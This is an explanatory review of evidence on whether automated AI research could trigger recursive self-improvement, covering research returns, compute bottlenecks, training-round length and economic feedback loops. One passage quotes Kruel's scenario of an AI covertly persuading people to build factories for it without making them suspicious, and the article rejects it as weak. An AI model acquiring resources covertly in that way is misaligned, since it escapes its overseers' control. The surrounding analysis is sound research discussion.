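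The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is assumed to cost people. At $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The results also depend on which record the agents start from. In trial runs from a 2024 record, the agents already knew some of the later improvements, so METR discarded those results. The March record already included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find.

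Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that supports the idea that agents do best where easy improvements remain. In two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to Karpathy's own small training program and kept about 20, which made training roughly 11% faster. Far fewer people had worked on that program than on NanoGPT, where 38 contributors had already made most of the obvious improvements.

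METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on NanoGPT. The study provides less evidence about people who work with agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The horizon also rose from zero to thousands of dollars within a few model generations. If agents' returns stop falling behind people's as budgets grow, the curves will no longer cross. METR thinks that if this happened across all of frontier AI development, it would amount to automated research by many definitions.

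### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

AlphaEvolve and the NanoGPT agents both work on problems where a computer can score each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could keep getting better at making training efficient without improving as quickly at running a business or choosing a medical treatment.

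Broad capability will also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep contributing to it. In one example, the sum from the first section, a + (b × c), was 1.12, which was enough for algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces by 0.2% the rate at which further gains improve broad capability. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues subtract 0.2 from the sum, which leaves 0.92. Improvement in algorithms would then keep accelerating while the growth of broad capability slowed.

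The difference between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check also matters for recursive self-improvement, because AI research includes both. Testers can quickly see whether a prompt or a faster way of running a model works. Finding out whether a new architecture helps at full scale may take millions of dollars of training compute. If further progress depends on research that is this hard to check, an AI that is good only at easily scored tasks will run out of things to improve.

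The evidence from 2026 fits narrow progress better than broad progress. AI has helped to prove famous theorems, and mathematicians and computers can check a proof. It did worse in Epoch AI's test of ordinary research work, which had no such check. But AI's abilities can expand quickly. In April, Cunningham and Shetty could still cite mathematics as a field where AI was solving only the easiest open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came seven months later. Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress, for instance if an agent that optimizes training found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. That would help most in work where feedback is slow and scarce.

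## Checking whether research can speed up without more computing power

If a company gained a million excellent AI researchers but no extra chips, how much faster would its models improve? A workforce that large is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. But these AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas and to train models based on them.

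A fixed stock of chips could hold research back in two ways. Experimental compute becomes the bottleneck if researchers have ideas faster than the company can test them. Training compute becomes the bottleneck if researchers find a method that improves results only in a training run larger than the chips allow.

### Two estimates that point opposite ways

A shortage of experimental compute matters less if researchers can make up for it, for example by designing each experiment more carefully. How far they can do so again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between research labor and experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They define research effort as

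[γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experimental compute, L is research labor and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is 1 or more, effort keeps growing as a company adds researchers to the same chips. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements and effort approaches a ceiling.

The method estimates σ from how companies respond to changes in prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A company that responds by doubling its compute per employee has a σ of 1. One that quadruples it has a σ of 2, and one that changes nothing has a σ of 0. In the data, compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, which gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, researchers can easily replace compute.

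Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from people to compute, which suggests that people could not easily replace the experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

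The table below applies the formula to these estimates, assuming the chips stay fixed. It gives compute a weight of two thirds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) roughly estimates that compute's share of research spending at OpenAI is close to that.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
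| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.89 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 3.2 | 170 | No limit |

The condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the return to research still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labor's share has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return in three fields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, and multiplying them by a labor share of one third gives between 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if a fixed human staff could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

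Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the result depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices.

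The estimate for raw compute is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. These two values are on opposite sides of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. The table shows that the difference is small for the first tenfold increase in labor and very large for a thousandfold increase.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

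The two versions differ in how much compute they assume a useful experiment takes. Suppose a company's largest training run and its experimental compute both grow 100-fold. If a useful experiment always takes the same amount of compute, the company can run 100 times as many. If a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute used in the largest run, the company can run only as many as before.

If the stock of chips were fixed, the largest training run would stop growing, so near-frontier experiments would not each need more computing power. The number of these experiments would stay the same while the number of AI researchers multiplied.

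Better algorithms don't solve this problem if experiments have to scale with the company's flagship model. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But the company would also use the method to train a better flagship. The method makes experimental and training compute more productive by the same factor, so the company could run no more experiments at the new scale than it ran at the old one.

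Chan and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments need this.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

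Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that small experiments can mislead when they tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

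The most important exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design, which needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, the gap reaches 352-fold even for an early version of the Transformer. Dividing compute better between model size and training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

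Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from growing compute, which made a few old ideas more valuable. At small scale, the total gain since 2012 could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from a decade of Moore's law.

This matters for the calibration in the section on whether gains lead to larger ones, which assumed that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the findings as efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a company with fixed chips got only the lower rate, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 42% instead of 15%. This case is pessimistic because a leading company's fixed stock of chips would still be enormous. The results are also extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29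 million parameters, and they stop in 2023, before companies put much compute into training models to reason.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues describes an extreme version of the problem. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme version it is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose that T is 100 and A is 50, which gives a capability of 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling A again to 200 adds nothing, because the algorithms are now too good for the available compute. If the company then doubles its compute, capability jumps to 40,000. AI researchers on fixed chips could go on inventing better algorithms indefinitely, but they would get no benefit from them until more chips arrived.

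Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to this argument. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than they would ever have, and couldn't have tested them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more out of runs of the existing size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. It is plausible here, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

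### What laboratories use their chips for

Companies' spending suggests that they value experiments highly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it, about $500 million, went to final training runs. Those runs included GPT-4.5, which would have cost about $400 million to train on 70,000 chips for four months at $2 per chip-hour, figures well within Epoch's ranges. The $4.5 billion not spent on final runs paid for experiments of various sizes, generating training text with models, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The totals are approximate because they come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

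Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar spending when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

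Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, which follow the leading companies, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Knowing which ideas worked for competitors apparently doesn't remove the need for tests.

This spending pattern doesn't show that research would stall if the supply of chips were fixed. Companies chose it when chips were getting cheaper and good researchers were scarce, and a company with a million AI researchers might use the same chips very differently. The totals also don't show whether the money went to many small experiments or a few large ones, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

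A company could shift compute between experiments and final runs, but this would help only once. If OpenAI had moved half of its 2024 experimental budget to final runs, those runs could have been 5.5 times as large. Giving up final runs altogether would have increased the experimental budget by only 11%.

OpenAI improved its models while using a smaller final training run. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. But OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period, so GPT-5 is not an example of progress without more computing power.

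### Getting more from the same chips

Better judgement about which ideas to test is the most direct way to save experiments. An agent whose ideas worked four times as often would get four times as many improvements from the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work. But choosing better can make someone who succeeds one time in five at most five times as successful. Further gains would require better ideas or smaller experiments.

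Smaller experiments could save much more compute, if their results hold for large models. A laboratory that can predict the outcome of a full training run from tests a thousandth of its size, instead of a hundredth, can run ten times as many tests with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments rises once and is then fixed again. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

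A laboratory that tested the Transformer at one small size would have underrated it, because its advantage grew with scale. Other methods might even look worse than their rivals until they are tested at a larger size. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's widening advantage with very small models by measuring the trend across several sizes. However, they already knew which design had won, and a laboratory choosing among hundreds of new ideas wouldn't.

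Many useful AI inventions needed little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under either a limit of eight advanced chips or a limit on total computation equal to what was used to train GPT-2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise finds that some advances don't depend on compute, so models can improve even when compute is scarce.

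However, Barnett counts inventions without weighting them by how much they helped. If two changes produced most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then being able to make half of the inventions may not yield half of the progress. Barnett also found that, for the inventions that needed a lot of compute, the amount required doubled each year.

Historical data can't settle whether research can speed up without more computing power, because the leading companies have added chips and researchers at the same time. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold. Estimating the effect of a thousandfold increase in labor without adding chips requires extrapolating far beyond this record.

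Current evidence suggests that a thousandfold increase in AI labor, using the same chips, would more plausibly speed up research by a few times, or perhaps tenfold, than by a hundredfold. At least some speed-up is likely, because experiments could be smaller and better chosen. Only the estimate for raw compute supports a hundredfold speed-up, and it changes greatly depending on how compute prices are calculated. Even a tenfold speed-up would fade if ideas got harder to find and nothing else grew.

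Compute is still growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A compute bottleneck would therefore tie AI progress to the supply of chips, but wouldn't stop it unless that supply stopped.

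### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many improvements each finds. Another is to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They also want to measure how much software progress comes from better data, because if most of it does, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely. The main obstacle is that a test at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, which very few organizations can afford.

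Researchers have done some work of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues tested how methods carry over to larger runs, although their own runs were small. METR's NanoGPT test kept the number of chips fixed, but METR combined the cost of running the agents with the cost of their experiments, so the result doesn't show whether the agents stalled for lack of compute or of good ideas.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomized experiment inside a laboratory among the data they wanted. The experiment would give teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

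Suppose managers expect progress to be 20% faster with twice the researchers and 50% faster with twice the compute. If σ is 1, doubling both should make progress 80% faster (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). A much higher estimate from managers for doubling both would suggest that labor and compute are complements, and a much lower one that they can easily replace each other. Managers have some experience of doubling a team, but none of multiplying its labor a thousandfold. To get closer to that, a company could run an experiment in which several teams get the same number of chips but 1, 10 or 100 times a baseline number of agents, and see at what point extra agents stop helping.

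## Checking how short each round of improvement can become

Extra chips and AI researchers let a company do more in each round of improvement, but each round may still take months. The time from one AI system to the successor it helped to build is called the generation time. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and argues that recent models of recursive self-improvement neglect it. In the basic growth equation, every tiny gain immediately starts to help with the next one, but real researchers have to wait for the improved system.

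### How the lengths of the rounds add up

Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, so any number of them fits within 12 months. If every round adds the same amount of capability, capability passes every finite level within the year.

Now suppose every round takes six months, so there are only 20 rounds in ten years. If capability starts at 2 and each round squares it, after ten years it has more than 315,000 digits. It is still finite then, and at every later date.

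Ord proves that growth can become unlimited in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to more than any limit. Even enormous gains can't make up for rounds whose total length is infinite. Rounds that keep getting shorter can still add up to an infinite time, as the third row of this table shows.

| Length of the rounds | 10 rounds take | 1,000 rounds take | Infinitely many take |
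|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on | Just under 12 months | Just under 12 months | 12 months |
| The same, but never less than half a month | 14 months | 42 years | Forever |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the round) | 18 months | 3.7 years | Forever |
| Always 6 months | 5 years | 500 years | Forever |

The second row shows the most realistic kind of acceleration. It matches the first row for most of the first year, but then the rounds stop getting shorter.

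### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power-law models from the section on whether gains lead to larger ones, dA/dt = kA^r, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it becomes infinite at some date. Ord points out a case in between:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, so it rises as A rises. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. If A starts at 10 and t is in years, A is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

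No value of r lets a power law describe a growth rate proportional to A log A, because under a power law each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the previous doubling's time. If r is above 1, every doubling is shorter by the same percentage, as with rounds of 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total time is finite. Under A log A growth, the doublings also get shorter, but roughly in the pattern 6, 3, 2, 1.5, so the total time has no limit.

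AI capability could outgrow every exponential without ever reaching infinity if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other. In continuous models this is a narrow exception, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily prevent it. But if each round of improvement takes time that can't shrink towards zero, this kind of growth is the normal result for any loop whose gains grow faster than its capability.

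### What fills a round

A round starts with the experiments described in the first section. Training comes next, and *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) summarizes its three stages. The first is pretraining on a huge amount of general text, the second is training on better and more specialized text, and the third is post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that can reason and use tools. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a company can't run all three at once for the same model. Testers then have to examine the model, and researchers have to start using it. Deliberate waiting periods between models would make each round longer.

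Epoch AI found in 2025, from 38 large language models, that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected the trend to end around 2027, when training runs would last about nine months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the length of a run is limited because one that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and so overtake one that started too early.

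A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g. A run of length L is worth L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months, and if they improved a hundredfold, it would be 2.4 months. Faster progress therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs.

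New models come out much more often than this. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship releases of seven companies and finds that the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall came from more companies releasing models, and each company releases one every one to two months. Many of these releases are small improvements. The investor Tunguz puts the median gap between large improvements at the frontier at about 3.5 months since November 2025, with no upward trend in the rate of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Our World in Data, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

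The interval between releases is a poor measure of generation time. It can be shorter than a generation because an AI company can work on several models at once or release several versions of one pretrained model, just as a car factory may finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. It can also be longer than a generation, because a company's own researchers may use a model well before the public does. Companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their generation times, and Ord suggests requiring them to do so for both pretraining and post-training.

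AI can shorten parts of a round. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That doesn't mean real training runs can become 52 times shorter, because engineers have already optimized their code. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

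### Why more effort may not shorten a round

In Burtsev's model, a gain in capability improves research only after a delay, τ. Each trip around the loop multiplies an extra gain by at most the reproduction number R, and no trip takes less than τ. If R is above 1, the extra gain therefore grows at a rate of at most

ln(R) / τ

however much research the company does. In the earlier example, with an R of 1.1 and a delay of six months, an extra gain grew by about 8% a year. Ten times as much research would raise this to about 18%, but no amount could raise it above 21% (1.1 squared). Shortening the delay to three months would lift the ceiling to 46%.

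With a larger R, the delay matters even more. If R is 2, an extra gain can at most double each year with a one-year delay, quadruple with a six-month delay, and grow tenfold with a 0.3-year delay. Burtsev uses these three delays in different scenarios, the shortest for laboratories that keep their work to themselves and the longest for rival blocs of countries that learn from each other slowly. All three delays are assumptions, and no company has published a measured value.

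A company with millions of AI researchers could shorten the round by doing its steps at the same time, but only up to a point. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives two reasons for this limit. One is that some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a new training method requires ten decisions in a row, with five options for each, and each test takes a week. If the company makes one decision at a time, testing its five options in parallel, it needs ten weeks and 50 tests. To finish in one week, it would have to test every combination at once, which would take almost ten million tests.

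The other reason is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, and to learn from and combine each other's results. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this, but not an unlimited one. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

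Standard growth models have no such limit, because in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. In Trammell's model, progress also depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard results still apply. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

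A return to research above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, but in this model, a return below 1 still rules one out when outside inputs are fixed. Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will matter in practice, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would help even if additional copies didn't. An experiment like the one at the end of the previous section could measure the limit, for example by having larger and larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for the same length of time.

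### Improvements that need no new training run

The best reply to these arguments is that a company can improve an AI system without training a new one from scratch. The company can write better prompts, provide better tools, make the model cheaper to run or fine-tune its weights. Some of these changes take minutes, and the improved system can start on the next change immediately.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates that once AI does all of the research, retraining slows the acceleration of progress by only about 20%. Without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because an AI company uses one of the doublings to halve the length of its training run instead of training a better model. Retraining matters more in the fastest scenarios.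 If one doubling would otherwise have been enough to double the pace, the company now needs two.

A second calculation by Forethought gives a longer delay. It supposes that AI takes over research suddenly, when a training run still takes 100 days and software efficiency would double about once a month. In one version, the calculated capability becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether companies have shortened their training runs before AI fully automates research.

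Both calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter, an assumption Ord rejects for the long run. But runs could get much shorter before they reach a limit. Seven halvings would bring a 100-day run below one day, if enough of the computation can be done in parallel and testing speeds up too.

Ord also doubts that the fastest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own harness within seconds, can sustain an explosion by themselves. These changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so useful ones would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how the NanoGPT agents exhausted the easier improvements. Quick changes can still make research more productive until the next model is ready.

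### How much progress could fit into a year

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement can get arbitrarily short, and expects each kind of loop to have some minimum time per round. Progress might then start at the speed of human research, accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

Progress could be very fast even if it stays exponential and never becomes infinite. Suppose that rounds of six months each make algorithms 1.73 times as efficient, which triples efficiency every year. If AI shortened the rounds to one month and each still brought the same gain, efficiency would rise 729-fold in a year, equal to six years of progress at the earlier rate. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

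One measure already shows a change of this size. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Less than a year of data on one kind of text is weak evidence about AI progress in general. Larger training runs may also explain part of the change, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model in the data Our World in Data presents. The trend also doesn't show whether rounds became shorter or the gains in each round became larger.

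Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But even a long run of accelerating progress wouldn't be a sign that capability would become infinite at some date. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite at every date.

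Some measures of capability could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that never failed at a certain kind of task would have an infinite time horizon on those tasks, although it might still be bad at everything else. Capability itself could grow without limit by some date only if the rounds of improvement shrank towards zero length, and nothing about training, testing or using a new model suggests that they can. A minimum of one month per round would rule out such growth but still allow up to twelve rounds a year.

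## Checking whether further rounds are affordable and wanted

A technology can be physically possible but too expensive to build. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel gives the example of antimatter weapons. Half a gram of antimatter would explode with the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but by Kruel's figures it would take two billion years to make. Recursive self-improvement could also fail if each round cost more than anyone could pay.

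The comparison with antimatter is a fair warning, but it isn't evidence that AI is anywhere near as expensive. Companies have already paid for many rounds, and the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years.

Even an affordable round can be a bad use of money. Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that a rational agent should increase its intelligence only if the gain is worth the computing power and time. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals with the intelligence it has or improve something else, such as its sensors. A laboratory faces the same choice, because the chips it uses to train and test its next model could instead serve customers with the current one.

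Kruel also argued that an AI needs chips and money to improve itself, but has to get them with the intelligence it has before the improvement. He thought the lack of advanced nanotechnology was an immense blow to the idea of explosive self-improvement, because the AI would have to persuade people to build factories for it without making them suspicious. This is a good objection to a story about one program acting in secret, but it has little force when a company openly sells its current model to pay for the next.

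### What a round costs

No company publishes the full cost of a round. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but that covers its customers' use as well as its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, but they found no data on what companies spend on running AI systems that do research.

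The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) cautions that such figures measure adoption, not research progress.

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By OpenAI's November report, the figure was $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Emberson fitted a trend to this kind of data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If use kept doubling every month for another year, the median researcher would use $9.8 million of AI a day, and 1,000 such researchers would use about $2.5 trillion in a year. The growth has to slow soon unless prices fall just as fast.

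Prices are falling, though they don't halve every month. According to OpenAI, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model nearly matches GPT-5.5's best performance at less than half the estimated cost. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "every enterprise now is thinking about spend".

The $2,400 is a list price, and OpenAI presumably spends less than that to run the models. But OpenAI also says demand for models is growing faster than capacity. If a chip running a researcher's agents could have served a paying customer instead, the list price is a reasonable estimate of what the company gives up, which is the cost that counts under Kruel's rule.

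Whether the agents are worth this much depends on what they replace. In OpenAI's autumn survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team to keep the agents. That makes six people with agents as useful as ten without, so each person's agents do the work of two thirds of a person. If one person's agents cost $2,400 a day, they break even when a researcher costs the company $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. Leading companies pay some researchers that much, but the survey question was hypothetical, and the median respondent may not be one of the people who use the most AI.

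### What a round earns

A whole round must also earn back its cost. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and keeps half of it after paying to run its models for customers. The next round uses $15 billion worth of chips, power, staff and AI labor, valued at what they could have earned elsewhere, and the company sells the new model for one year. To break even, the company needs $30 billion more revenue that year than it would have had without the new model.

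If revenue would have stayed at $50 billion without the new model, it has to rise by 60%. If revenue would have fallen to $35 billion because customers left for better models elsewhere, a 30% rise from $50 billion is enough. Competition therefore makes each round easier to justify, even though it may leave every company with less profit.

Recent revenue growth has been far above either hurdle. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, although forecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. Some of this growth comes from people gradually discovering and adopting existing models, rather than from better ones.

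Outside investment, rather than revenue, finances most of the companies' spending, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the company's November 2026 offering of shares worth about $81 billion. The first day's trading valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are betting on profits from models that don't exist yet, so if they lost confidence, they could stop funding the companies even if the research was going well.

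A crash wouldn't necessarily undo what investors had already paid to build. Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that an optimistic valuation can have permanent effects even if it later proves too high, because the investment expands the economy's productive capacity. Whoever bought the data centers could still use them, though chips wear out and become obsolete much sooner than buildings do.

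### How the money feeds back

Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which improves AI again. This economic loop can run inside one company, or through a whole economy if AI raises national output and some of the extra output goes into research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research helps other fields. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity (mathematically infinite growth) within six years.

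The 5% is surprisingly low, but the other condition is hard to meet. No company had fully automated its software research by November 2026, and Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance is a main point of dispute.

For a single company, the formula of Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Let *x* be the proportional rise in a company's budget for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With the values from their calibration, and with compute making up two thirds of research spending, progress accelerates if

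0.56 + 6.5x + 4.3x > 1

The first term, 0.56, is the effect of the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms on fixed chips. The second is the effect of larger training runs, and the third is the effect of more experiments and more AI labor. The sum exceeds 1 when *x* is above 0.04, so each point would have to raise the budget by only about 4%. If AI helps research as little as METR's assessment of Anthropic implies, the first term falls to 0.22 and the threshold rises to about 7%.

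Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. If revenue tripled each year over that period, it grew by 9% or 10% for each point gained, which is above both thresholds. A loop in which revenue buys more chips could therefore sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone couldn't. This wouldn't meet the stricter definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which holds compute fixed, but it could change the world just as much.

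The calculation probably makes the loop look too strong. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, and it assumes that a company can get chips as soon as it can pay for them, without raising their price. These assumptions about chips are roughly true for one company but false for a whole industry competing for the same chips. Training compute has also grown at a fairly steady four- to fivefold a year since 2010, whereas a loop above the threshold should accelerate growth. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this condition themselves, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

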